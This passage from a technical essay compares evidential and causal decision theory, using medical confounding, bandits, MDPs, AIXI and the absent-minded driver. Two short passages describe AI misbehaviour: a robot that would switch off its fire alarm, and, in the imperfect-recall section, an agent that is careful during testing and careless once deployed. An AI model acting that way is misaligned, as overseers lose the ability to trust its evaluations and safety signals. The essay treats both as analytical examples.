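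Much of the disagreement therefore concerns how an EDT agent may justify its probabilities. Vassend points out that without any restriction on them, EDT could be made to match CDT's recommendations in every case. In the lesion example, a designer could enter the whole population's cancer rate for both smokers and non-smokers, without mentioning a tickle. Shpitser's restriction is too strict, since it commits EDT to mistakes that most of its defenders would disown.

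### Vassend's computer

Vassend also argues that conditioning on confounders cannot always reproduce causal reasoning, even outside Newcomblike problems. His example is a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes, whose owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. Leaving the computer alone will not change how it runs, and tinkering will probably make it worse, so the owner should leave it alone.

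He represents such a system with three variables. U influences X, and the system works if U and X are in the same state:

```
U ----> X
|       |
+-> E <-+
```

Vassend gives no exact probabilities, so say that U is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2 and that X matches it 95% of the time. The system then works 95% of the time. If the owner forces X into either state, X no longer follows U and matches it only half the time:

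| Act | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 95% |
| Force X into state 1 | 50% |
| Force X into state 2 | 50% |

Merely observing X in state 1 would leave the chance at 95%, because U would probably be in state 1 too. An agent that confused forcing with observing would see no harm in forcing X. Adjusting for the confounder U corrects the scores for the two forced acts, but it gives no score to leaving the system alone, because that is not a value of X.

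Vassend's main argument concerns two claims that together justify leaving the computer alone:

1. Leaving it alone does not change the probability that it works.
2. Either kind of interference lowers that probability.

CDT can accept both. It starts with the undisturbed system, and doing nothing leaves the graph and its probabilities as they were. Under EDT, he argues, the claims contradict each other, because the overall probability that the system works is an average over the acts:

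P(works) = Σ P(works | act) × P(act)

Suppose the owner is 80% likely to leave the system alone and 10% likely to force X into each of its two states. Then P(works) is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, so leaving the system alone raises the probability from 86% to 95%, contrary to the first claim. Observing more variables would not remove this difference, because an average is below its highest term whenever a lower term has any weight.

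The proof does not cover the case where the lower terms have zero weight. Vassend requires only that *some* assignment of probabilities to the agent's acts produce the average, and the agent need not have beliefs about those acts. Assigning probability 1 to leaving the system alone produces the average and makes P(works) 95%, as both claims require. The 50% figures remain defined because he treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them by division. So an EDT agent can hold both claims, but only if its overall probabilities are those of somebody certain not to interfere, which is odd for an owner who is still deciding.

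An EDT agent can also give up the first claim. It still scores leaving the computer alone at 95% and interfering at 50%, so it makes the right choice. Vassend accepts this but thinks it has a drawback. If the computer has failed about once every three weeks, the natural probability that it will work next week is 2/3. An EDT agent cannot adopt that figure as its overall probability without considering how likely it is to interfere.

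The drawback seems small. If the owner left the computer alone during those weeks, the record is evidence about P(works | leave it alone), so the EDT agent can set that probability to 2/3 and compare its options without an overall probability. Vassend's point about the forced acts is stronger. The joint distribution of U, X and E does not contain the 50% figures until somebody adds the acts to the model, and they are added in this way because forcing X breaks its link with U. His example therefore shows that the recipe "condition on the confounders" is incomplete, but not that EDT gives bad advice once the model includes the acts.

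### Networks and working systems

A standard decision network already includes the agent's possible acts. "Leave it alone" can be one value of the decision node, alongside the two kinds of tinkering, and the designer supplies outcome probabilities for each. The node's only parents are observations, which the solver treats as true, and the solver scores every action without using its probability. These rules satisfy the conditions for agreement by construction. Demski considers it silly to have a special name for Bayesian networks that represent decisions, but a commenter on *CDT=EDT=UDT* defends the separate node types. They mark the agent's action as the variable the solver sets, rather than, say, the prediction in Newcomb's problem. This would not be obvious from the arrows alone.

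A working system may violate the conditions even if its designer drew such a network. For example, its output may depend on a faulty component or a random seed that it does not monitor but somebody else can read. Scott Garrabrant, another participant in the MIRI exchange, thinks ideal Bayesian reasoners can rely on the tickle defense but no actual agent reasons that well. He considers EDT philosophically correct but expects CDT's structure to cope better with an agent's imperfections.

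Prediction markets, which a commenter on Christiano's post raises as a difficulty, provide a practical case. Traders bet on what will happen *if* a government adopts a policy, and members of the public use the prices to decide whether to support it. Say that the government has a confidential forecast, which predicts a recession 30% of the time and is always right. It adopts a stimulus after 80% of the bad forecasts and 10% of the good ones. Unemployment is 8% in a recession and 5% otherwise, and the stimulus lowers it by one point in either case:

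| | Stimulus | No stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Average unemployment when the government chooses | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Average unemployment if somebody sets the policy regardless of the forecast | 4.9% | 5.9% |

Accurate market prices would match the first row, because the traders are betting on the government's own choice. A program that used those prices to choose policies would reject a stimulus that always reduces unemployment. The government could see the benefit by conditioning on its forecast, but the program has only the prices.

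## Getting the probabilities from data

The program that relied on prediction markets had accurate figures for policies the government chose, but it needed figures for policies it chose itself. Software that learns from records can make the same mistake, even if its designer draws the right network and uses a standard solver, which treats the action as set from outside. If the designer fills in the outcome table by counting past cases, the counts come from people who had reasons for their choices, and those reasons may also be connected with the outcome.

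### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital wants a program to decide which patients should get a drug. Half of the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Until now doctors have made the choice, treating 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The records of 1,000 patients look like this:

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
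| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The drug raises survival by 20 percentage points in severe patients and 10 points in mild ones. But treated patients survive less often overall than untreated patients, because most of those treated were already severely ill.

If the designer leaves severity out and enters the bottom row, the program will score treatment at 0.58 and no treatment at 0.70, so it will withhold the drug from everybody. When doctors chose who got the drug, 64% of patients survived. If the program chose, 55% would survive, which is 90 more deaths per 1,000 patients. If everybody had been treated, 70% would have survived.

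### The adjustment formula

Let s be severity, a the treatment and o the outcome. The records follow the distribution

P(s, a, o) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(o | a, s)

The middle factor describes how the doctors chose. A program that takes over the choice replaces the doctors, so do(a) deletes this factor and leaves the others alone. Adding up what remains over the values of s gives the adjustment formula:

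P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(s) × P(o | a, s)

Ordinary conditioning gives a similar sum with different weights:

P(o | a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(o | a, s)

Conditioning weights the survival rates by how common severe illness is among patients who received that treatment, while the adjustment formula weights them by how common it is among all patients:

| | Conditioning | Adjusting for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 |
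| Do not treat | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 |

Ilya Shpitser gives the general rule in a comment on the LessWrong post *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, where s stands for all the direct causes of the action. The formula is for a program that has severity in its training records but must choose without that information. A program that is given each patient's severity does not need the averaging, because it can compare 50% with 30% for a severe patient and 90% with 80% for a mild one.

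### When adjustment fails

The formula needs survival rates for every combination of treatment and severity. If doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and the survival rate for that group would be 0 divided by 0. More data from the same doctors would not supply the missing rate.

More often, the records lack the confounder. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes PREDICT, a New Zealand model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of more than 400,000 people. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for blood pressure, it gives a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. She should still keep taking her tablets. The model has no entry for an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, which leads doctors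 to prescribe the medication and also raises the risk.

Adjusting for too many variables can be as bad as adjusting for too few. Suppose the hospital's drug works by clearing an infection within a week, which happens in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones. Severe patients survive 60% of the time if the infection clears and 20% if it does not. For mild patients, the figures are 95% and 75%. These numbers reproduce the survival rates in the records. A designer who adjusts for clearance as well as severity will wrongly conclude that the drug does nothing, because patients with the same severity and the same clearance are equally likely to survive with or without it.

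Van Geloven and colleagues suspect that a similar error explains a finding about COVID-19. A model fitted to the records of 17 million British adults gave smokers a lower risk of death than non-smokers, but it adjusted for respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. Some policymakers took the result as evidence that smoking was protective, although the model's developers had warned against reading it causally.

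The choice of whose records to keep can also create a misleading association. For example, several models of patients with heart disease predict lower mortality for those who are obese. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have some other cause, such as a genetic one, which may be more dangerous and which gaining weight would not remove.

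Sometimes another variable can make up for a missing confounder. If the hospital recorded clearance but not severity, its records would show these survival rates:

| | Infection cleared | Not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 67% | 31% |
| Untreated | 88% | 64% |

Shpitser's comment includes a formula for this case:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(c | a) × Σ P(o | a′, c) × P(a′)

Here c is clearance, and the inner sum runs over both values of treatment, a′. Half the patients were treated, so the inner sum is (0.67 + 0.88)/2 = 0.775 for a cleared infection and (0.31 + 0.64)/2 = 0.475 for one that persists. The drug scores 0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.70, and withholding it scores 0.25 × 0.775 + 0.75 × 0.475 = 0.55. These figures are correct, even though the calculation doesn't use severity. The method works only if the drug affects survival entirely through clearance and severity affects clearance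 only through the doctor's choice of treatment, neither of which the table can confirm.

If the records include neither severity nor clearance, they only narrow the survival rates to wide ranges. Treated survivors make up 29% of all patients. Nobody knows how the untreated half would have done on the drug, so if everyone were treated, between 29% and 79% would survive. By the same reasoning, if nobody were treated, between 35% and 85% would survive. The ranges overlap, so these records cannot show whether the drug helps. *Causal Gaussian Processes for Robust Treatment Effect Evaluation with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) presents a method for such data that produces a probability distribution over the possible effects. A designer who uses such a method can at least see how uncertain the table is before giving it to a solver that requires a single number.

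### Why randomising works

If the hospital chose treatments by tossing a coin, severity could not influence the choice. P(a | s) would be 50% for every patient, so P(s | a) would equal P(s), and the two sets of weights would be the same. Simple counting would then give the right answer. Of 1,000 patients, 250 severe and 250 mild ones would get the drug, and 125 + 225 = 350 of those 500 would survive, or 70%. Of the 500 who did not get the drug, 75 + 200 = 275 would survive, or 55%.

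It would do so even if nobody had recorded severity or thought of it, because the coin flip is independent of all the patients' traits. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed randomised experiments for this reason, according to Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015). In small trials, the groups can still differ by chance.

If a programmer labels a table P(o | do(a)) but fills it with the doctors' raw survival rates, the entries are still P(o | a), because relabelling the table does not randomise the treatments.

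Comparing observational and experimental data can reveal a hidden confounder. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, a test for whether an action and a later outcome have a hidden common cause. When the experimenter holds their other known causes fixed, they have one if and only if observing some value of the action gives different probabilities for the outcome than setting it does. A hospital that saw 58% among treated patients in its records and 70% in a trial would know that its doctors had been choosing treatments based on something that also affected the outcome.

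### Shpitser's HIV patients

Shpitser's objection to EDT uses the example of HAART, a combination of HIV drugs that saves lives but that doctors give mainly to their sickest patients. Treated patients therefore die more often than untreated ones, and he argues that a doctor who withheld HAART for that reason would go to jail for malpractice.

His full example has two treatments:

```
Treatment 1 --> Vitals --> Treatment 2 --> Death
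                  ^                          ^
                  |                          |
                  +------ Hidden health -----+
```

Treatment 1 also has arrows to Treatment 2 and to Death. A coin flip determines the first treatment. A doctor chooses the second by a known rule, after looking at the patient's vital signs. The patient's underlying health, which nobody records, affects the vital signs and the risk of death.

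He gives no figures, so suppose that doctors give the second treatment to 90% of patients with poor vital signs and 10% of the others, and that the records show the following:

| | Share with poor vital signs after the first decision | Deaths, poor vital signs | Deaths, good vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAART both times | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| HAART neither time | 60% | 70% | 15% |

Of the patients who received HAART both times, 86% had poor vital signs, because the doctors sought out such patients for the second treatment. Of those who never received it, only 14% did. The raw death rates are therefore 35% with HAART and 23% without. Extending the adjustment formula to two treatments gives

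P(death | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(v | a₁) × P(death | a₁, v, a₂)

where v is the state of the vital signs. With HAART both times, the result is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 19%. Without it, the result is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 48%. The hidden health variable drops out because the doctors could not see it either. The weights are P(v | a₁) instead of P(v) because the first treatment changes the vital signs, and averaging over all patients alike would discard that part of its benefit.

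*Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* replies that the death rates in the records concern other patients. EDT needs the probability that *this* patient will die if *this* agent gives the drug, but it doesn't specify how to estimate that probability, so the agent may use a causal model. The post calls this view "Estimated Evidential Decision Theory".

A careful evidentialist can solve the example. At the second visit, the agent has seen the vital signs and conditions on them. The doctors chose the second treatment using only the first treatment and the vital signs, so among patients who match on both, the second treatment is no evidence of hidden health. Every term on the right of the formula is an ordinary conditional probability. But the evidentialist also has to know that the doctors used nothing else, which can't be learned from the counts. If the doctors had also responded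 to how ill a patient looked, the same calculation could give the wrong answer.

Shpitser would still call this CDT, but he limits his claim for that theory to problems that meet several conditions. The agent must know the causal structure, which must have no loops. The agent's utility must depend on outcomes within that structure, and its action must break the links between the action and its usual causes. The problem must also not be so odd that it needs something like timeless decision theory (TDT).

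Another commenter on the post considers what a programmer can automate. A robot built to avoid fires might have a model with two variables, Fire and Alarm. If it scores its actions by P(fire | alarm), it will switch the alarm off, because fires are rarer when the alarm is silent. A person knows that a silent alarm is poor evidence of safety if somebody has switched it off. The programmer can account for this in the model by adding a variable for the switch or by using do(a).

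The HIV example is relevant to software even if evidentialists reject the raw death rates, because a program can't use intuition to correct its estimates. If its probabilities come from raw counts, it will withhold HAART, even if its designer accepts causal decision theory.

### When the agent's own inclination is evidence

A randomised trial gives the average effect of an action on its participants. Bareinboim and colleagues show that an agent can do better than by relying on this average if its own inclination carries information about a hidden confounder. They use a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates.

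In their example, a casino has noticed that gamblers choose between two machines according to whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Sober gamblers prefer machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they are on, while drunk gamblers do the reverse. The gamblers are unaware of this. The casino installs machines that detect drunkenness and adjust the chance of winning. The four situations are equally common, and bold type marks the machine that the gambler is inclined to play:

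| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors send players to machines at random and find that each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time. Gamblers who follow their inclination win only 15% of the time on either machine. Neither figure is a reason to prefer one machine to the other.

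The useful figures come from grouping the gamblers by which machine they are drawn to. Those drawn to machine 1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. They win (10% + 20%)/2 = 15% of the time on machine 1 and (50% + 40%)/2 = 45% on machine 2. For those drawn to machine 2, the figures are reversed. A gambler should therefore notice which machine is tempting and play the other one.

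The corresponding rule is to choose the action a with the highest expected payout among cases in which the agent was inclined towards x. Bareinboim and colleagues tested it in simulations of 1,000 plays, repeated 1,000 times. They used versions of Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that tries each machine in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best. Their measure was regret, the shortfall compared with a player who knows the hidden factors and always picks the better machine:

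| | Casino example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Treats its inclination as an observation | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also starts with data from ordinary gamblers | 0.9 | 4.7 |

In the second example, the two naive methods recommend different machines. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but players assigned a machine at random win 35% and 37.5%. Always playing machine 2 is the best fixed choice, but a player who always goes against their inclination wins 45% of the time.

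Most of the improvement came from treating the inclination as an observation. The learner then used data from ordinary gamblers instead of testing for itself what happens when it follows its inclination. Both gains were measured in a simulated casino designed to pay less to gamblers who follow their inclinations, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about other settings.

The result does not favor EDT over CDT, because the method that failed used do(a) while ignoring evidence that the agent had. A causal agent that notices its inclination should also use P(o | do(a), x). The inclination here plays the same role as the feeling in the tickle defense.

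The same idea would work in the hospital if nobody could record severity. Doctors could write down what they intend to do, and a coin could then decide the treatment:

| | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor intended to treat | 58% | 40% |
| Doctor intended not to treat | 82% | 70% |

The doctors' recorded intentions reflect what they knew about severity. The drug is better in both rows of this example, but if it had serious side effects, it might be worth giving only to patients in the upper row, who benefit more.

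Online recommendations can involve hidden confounders too. *Contextual Bandits with Latent Confounders* (Sen, 2016) models a system in which an unobserved trait of the user affects how well each item does. The system sees only a context, such as browsing history, that correlates with the trait. If there are far fewer types of user than contexts or items, a learner can estimate the hidden types from the pattern of rewards. The model is theoretical, though motivated by recommendation and advertising, so it doesn't show how often deployed recommenders have this problem.

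### The pneumonia model

The best-known practical case dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers in the United States were testing whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

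Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there was very effective. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The model estimated P(death | asthma) under the usual care, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have repaired the asthma rule, but they couldn't tell what similar rules a network had learned. For example, it might have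 learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant patients also received extra care.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It learned the asthma rule again and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because such patients get earlier or more aggressive care. An expert could delete or reverse these terms to prevent the obvious mistake, but the missing number would still be unknown because the records don't show how asthma patients would do at home.

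In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict costs and deaths under the care that patients will actually receive, so P(death | asthma) is the right quantity. The same table is dangerous in a program that decides whom to admit.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

The hospital would probably have discovered the asthma error if it had acted on the model, because asthma patients sent home would have died more often than predicted. Acting on a model with other errors can make it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model to predict whether patients will survive six months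 and treats only those with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

To put numbers on this, say that half of the patients have fast-growing tumors. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the other half:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumors | 80% (treated) | 80% (treated) |
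| Survival, fast-growing tumors | 50% (treated) | 30% (untreated) |
| Survival overall | 65% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

Conversely, a model can score worse because doctors use it to help patients. Suppose a model correctly assigns half of a population a 30% risk of heart attack and the other half a 10% risk, and doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its risk to 15%. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, so a hospital might withdraw it even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

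Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates, would reveal a change in both cases. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 30% of them survive. A change in calibration can be good or bad, though. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays perfectly calibrated after it starts to guide treatment, it is useless for the decision, because it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

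The proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. The proofs and simulations show that accurate models can do this kind of harm, but not how many do. They also show that measuring a model's accuracy, before or after deployment, is no substitute for measuring the effect of acting on its predictions.

Retraining on the new records would not solve the radiotherapy problem, because the hospital no longer treats fast-growing tumors and so collects no further evidence that treatment helps. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same risk for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, even fewer of them may survive, and the hospital could miss later improvements in the technology.

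### Medical decision support in 2026

Recent reviews suggest that many medical models still estimate outcomes under usual care. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026) concludes that most models in its field do this, and warns that a high predicted risk does not show that a particular therapy will help. *Beyond pCR Prediction* (2026) reviews models for breast cancer treatment before surgery. The response models it appraises predict how tumors will respond to a fixed course of treatment, and an earlier appraisal it cites found no study that compared treatment strategies.

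A model of this kind can still be useful. For instance, a nurse may check high-risk patients more often without assuming that the model can show which treatment they need. Problems arise when software uses the prediction to compare treatments.

Studies of models in use often have confounders of their own. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) lists a sepsis model at a hospital in San Diego. Deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospital introduced it, but the study compared 705 days before with 145 days after, and other changes over that period could explain some of the fall.

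Another 2026 study, *Deep Generative Model of Macrophage Immune Response for Hepato-intestinal Tumor Therapy Optimization*, examined 156 cancer patients for whom a model and the doctor initially recommended different treatments. Half received the model's choice and half the doctor's original plan, and doctors decided who got which. The researchers adjusted for tumor type, general fitness, earlier treatment and a tumor marker. If the doctors also based their decisions on anything else, the comparison has the same flaw as the hospital's drug records. The study describes the analysis as exploratory.

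Van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint recommends a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some doctors, chosen at random, and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. This measures the effect of giving doctors the model, including cases where they ignore or misread it. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) calls such trials the gold standard for decision support and says that evidence on the impact of sepsis models remains scarce. *Risk prediction models for enteral feeding intolerance in critically ill patients* (2026), a review of models that predict whether patients will tolerate tube feeding, found no study that had tested whether acting on the predictions improved care.

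## Decisions over many steps

Shpitser's HIV patients received two treatments, and the choice of the second depended on how the patient had responded to the first. Software such as a game player or a robot controller makes long chains of decisions like this. Designers usually model such a chain as a Markov decision process (MDP), which extends the expected-utility calculation from one action to many.

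### Markov decision processes

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a table P(s′ | s, a) with the probability that state s′ comes next. The agent sees the current state before it acts. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here.

The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there if it chooses well. Rewards one step later count for less, by a discount factor γ. The Bellman equation defines each state's value in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

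V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Say that a factory machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 10 a day and wears it out 20% of the time. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. A repair takes a day, earns nothing and makes the machine good. If γ is 0.9, the best policy is to run a good machine and repair a worn one:

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × V(good) + 0.2 × V(worn)) ≈ 84.7

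V(worn) = 0 + 0.9 × V(good) ≈ 76.3

Running the worn machine for one more day would score only 4 + 0.9 × 76.3 = 72.6, although it earns more that day.

The table P(s′ | s, a) has a conditioning bar, but the equation uses it as the effect of an action. It compares what would follow a repair with what would follow a day's running, and has no term for what a decision to repair might reveal about the machine. A decision to repair would reveal nothing anyway, because the agent can already see the state. With a policy π, the probability of a whole run is

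P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Conditioning on the current state and action cancels the policy's factor, and do(a) deletes it, as in the one-step proof for decision networks. Both operations leave the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), so CDT and EDT give the same values.

This agreement can fail if the state leaves out something that influences both the action and what happens next, such as severity in the hospital example.

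In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. It keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities after every step. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a machine is good and runs it for a day, and a good machine has an 80% chance of staying good. The chance that the machine is still good is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If a good machine rattles 10% of the time and a worn one 60% of the time, a rattle lowers that chance to 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.168) = 30%. The action enters the calculation only through its effect on the machine. Causal and evidential decision theory still agree as long as the agent remembers its observations and actions and bases its choices only on them.

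### AIXI

MDP planners start with a table of probabilities. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, starts without knowing what kind of environment it is in. It considers every program that could be producing its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and returns a percept after each one. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits. The combined weight of a series of percepts is

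Σ 2^(−length of q), over all programs q that return e₁ … eₘ when given a₁ … aₘ

AIXI discards the programs that do not fit what it has seen so far. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs, assuming it will keep choosing this way. No computer can carry out the full calculation.

jacob_cannell cited AIXI as an agent that uses EDT. But the sum contains no probability for an action. Actions are inputs, so EDT has no evidence to draw from them, and CDT has no arrow to cut. The same design rules out any dependence on how the agent is built. A program q receives the actions and nothing else, so it must treat two agents with different source code in the same way if they take the same actions. AIXI therefore cannot represent a predictor that reads its code.

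AIXI could still learn to take one box if it played Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The payment comes after the choice, so a short program that pays $1 million whenever the input is "one box" would fit what AIXI has observed. AIXI would then treat the prediction as an effect of its choice, like a decision network with an arrow from Choice to Prediction. With transparent boxes, however, the contents appear in the percept before the choice, and no program can make that percept depend on an action it has not yet received.

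*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, which Hutter wrote with Tom Everitt and Jan Leike, calls a model of this kind "dualistic" because it separates the agent from its environment. This separation is accurate for a program playing chess, but not for an agent whose environment contains information about it, such as a copy of its code.

### Hidden states that influence actions

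Everitt, Leike and Hutter replace the dualistic model with one in which a hidden state z, fixed at the start, can influence both percepts and actions:

P(z, a₁, e₁, a₂, e₂, …) = P(z) × Π P(aₜ | z, past) × P(eₜ | z, past, aₜ)

The factor P(aₜ | z, past) is the agent's model of its own behavior, which AIXI lacks. It gives every action a positive probability, as EDT requires. As in the Bellman equation, the value of an action is the expected utility of the next percept plus the value of what follows. The sequential theories differ in the probability they use for that percept:

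| | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(eₜ \| past, aₜ) |
| Policy-evidential | P(eₜ \| past, aₜ, the policy for all later steps) |
| Causal | P(eₜ \| past, do(aₜ)) |

EDT has two versions because an agent can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence about z. CDT has only one version because setting future actions from outside gives no information about z. The next percept therefore has the same probability under do(policy) and do(action).

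The action-evidential theory weights the hidden states by P(z | past, aₜ), and the causal theory weights them by P(z | past). If z has only one possible value, these weights are the same and the two theories agree. A designer can produce this agreement by accident by merging all the hidden states into one and treating what they explained as random noise. This leaves every observable probability unchanged, so the action-evidential agent behaves as before, but the causal agent may not. The paper leaves open how a designer should decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

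Their main example concerns a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Half of all people have it. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4, and leaving it untreated costs 10. People who skip the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Of 1,000 people who skip the doctor:

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Meet no kitten | 400 | 0 |
| Meet a kitten and pet it | 80 | 100 |
| Meet a kitten and leave it | 20 | 400 |

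People who meet no kitten learn at once that they are ill. An action-evidential agent would not pet a kitten, because petting is a sign of infection. It values skipping the doctor at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10 × 20/420) ≈ −4.3, so it pays the doctor. A causal agent would pet the kitten, because petting does not affect whether it is infected. One in six people who meet a kitten is infected, so this agent values skipping the doctor at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1 − 10/6) = −4.4 and also pays.

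The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it would not pet a kitten if it met one, and it treats this as evidence that it is healthy. The paper gives this plan a value of about −3.5, but the figure depends on an arbitrary detail. In the formal model, even the 400 people who meet no kitten must make a second choice, between two meaningless options that each have a probability of 50%. Conditioning on a complete policy therefore halves the weight of that group. Without the meaningless choice, the plan scores −10 × 420/820 ≈ −5.1, and the agent sees the doctor.

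The argument works better if petting is a disposition that people have whether or not they meet a kitten. Of the 500 people who would leave a kitten alone, 100 are infected, so skipping the doctor scores −2. So conditioning on a policy is ambiguous when parts of the policy are never used.

In another example, the agent can look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, the causal agent expects $501,000 whether it looks or not. The action-evidential agent refuses to look, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents. The policy-evidential theory values "look, then take one box" at $990,000, the same as not looking. But the agent would abandon that plan after seeing the million, because taking both boxes would then be worth $1,001,000. The policy must be one that the agent will still want to follow at each step, so this agent doesn't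 look either.

### The absent-minded driver

Hidden states are not the only way to break the agreement between the theories. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a problem in 1997 that contains no predictor and no hidden cause, only an agent that forgets. A driver passes up to two junctions that look identical, and cannot remember at the second whether there has been a first:

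```
Start --> Junction 1 --continue--> Junction 2 --continue--> 1
              |                        |
            exit                     exit
              v                        v
              0                        4
```

The driver has to use the same rule at both junctions. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability p each time, the expected payoff is

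4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest when p is 2/3, at 4/3. Randomising therefore beats both fixed rules, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives a variant in which the driver succeeds only by taking the second exit. Any fixed rule fails, but a driver who continues with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time.

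Software need not forget, but *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons why designers might build agents that do. Privacy rules may forbid a driving assistant from storing information about the person at the wheel. Developers may also test an agent in simulation and then deploy it without any memory of the test. The absent-minded driver's payoffs could describe this testing case. An agent that acts carelessly in the test is never deployed and gets 0. An agent that is careful in the test gets 4 if it is careless once deployed and 1 if it stays careful.

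### Choosing at the junction

A driver can easily find the policy p = 2/3 before setting out. A driver who chooses at a junction also needs a belief about which junction it is, because exiting is right at the second and wrong at the first. That belief depends on the driver's own policy, since a driver who always exits never reaches the second junction.

The driver can form the belief in two common ways. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each situation by how often the agent expects to be in it. The driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability p, so at p = 2/3 the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5. The self-sampling assumption (SSA), in the version used here, first assigns a probability to each complete trip and then divides it equally among the junctions on that trip. A trip that reaches only the first junction has probability 1/3 and a trip that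 reaches both has probability 2/3, so the first junction gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 and the second gets 1/3.

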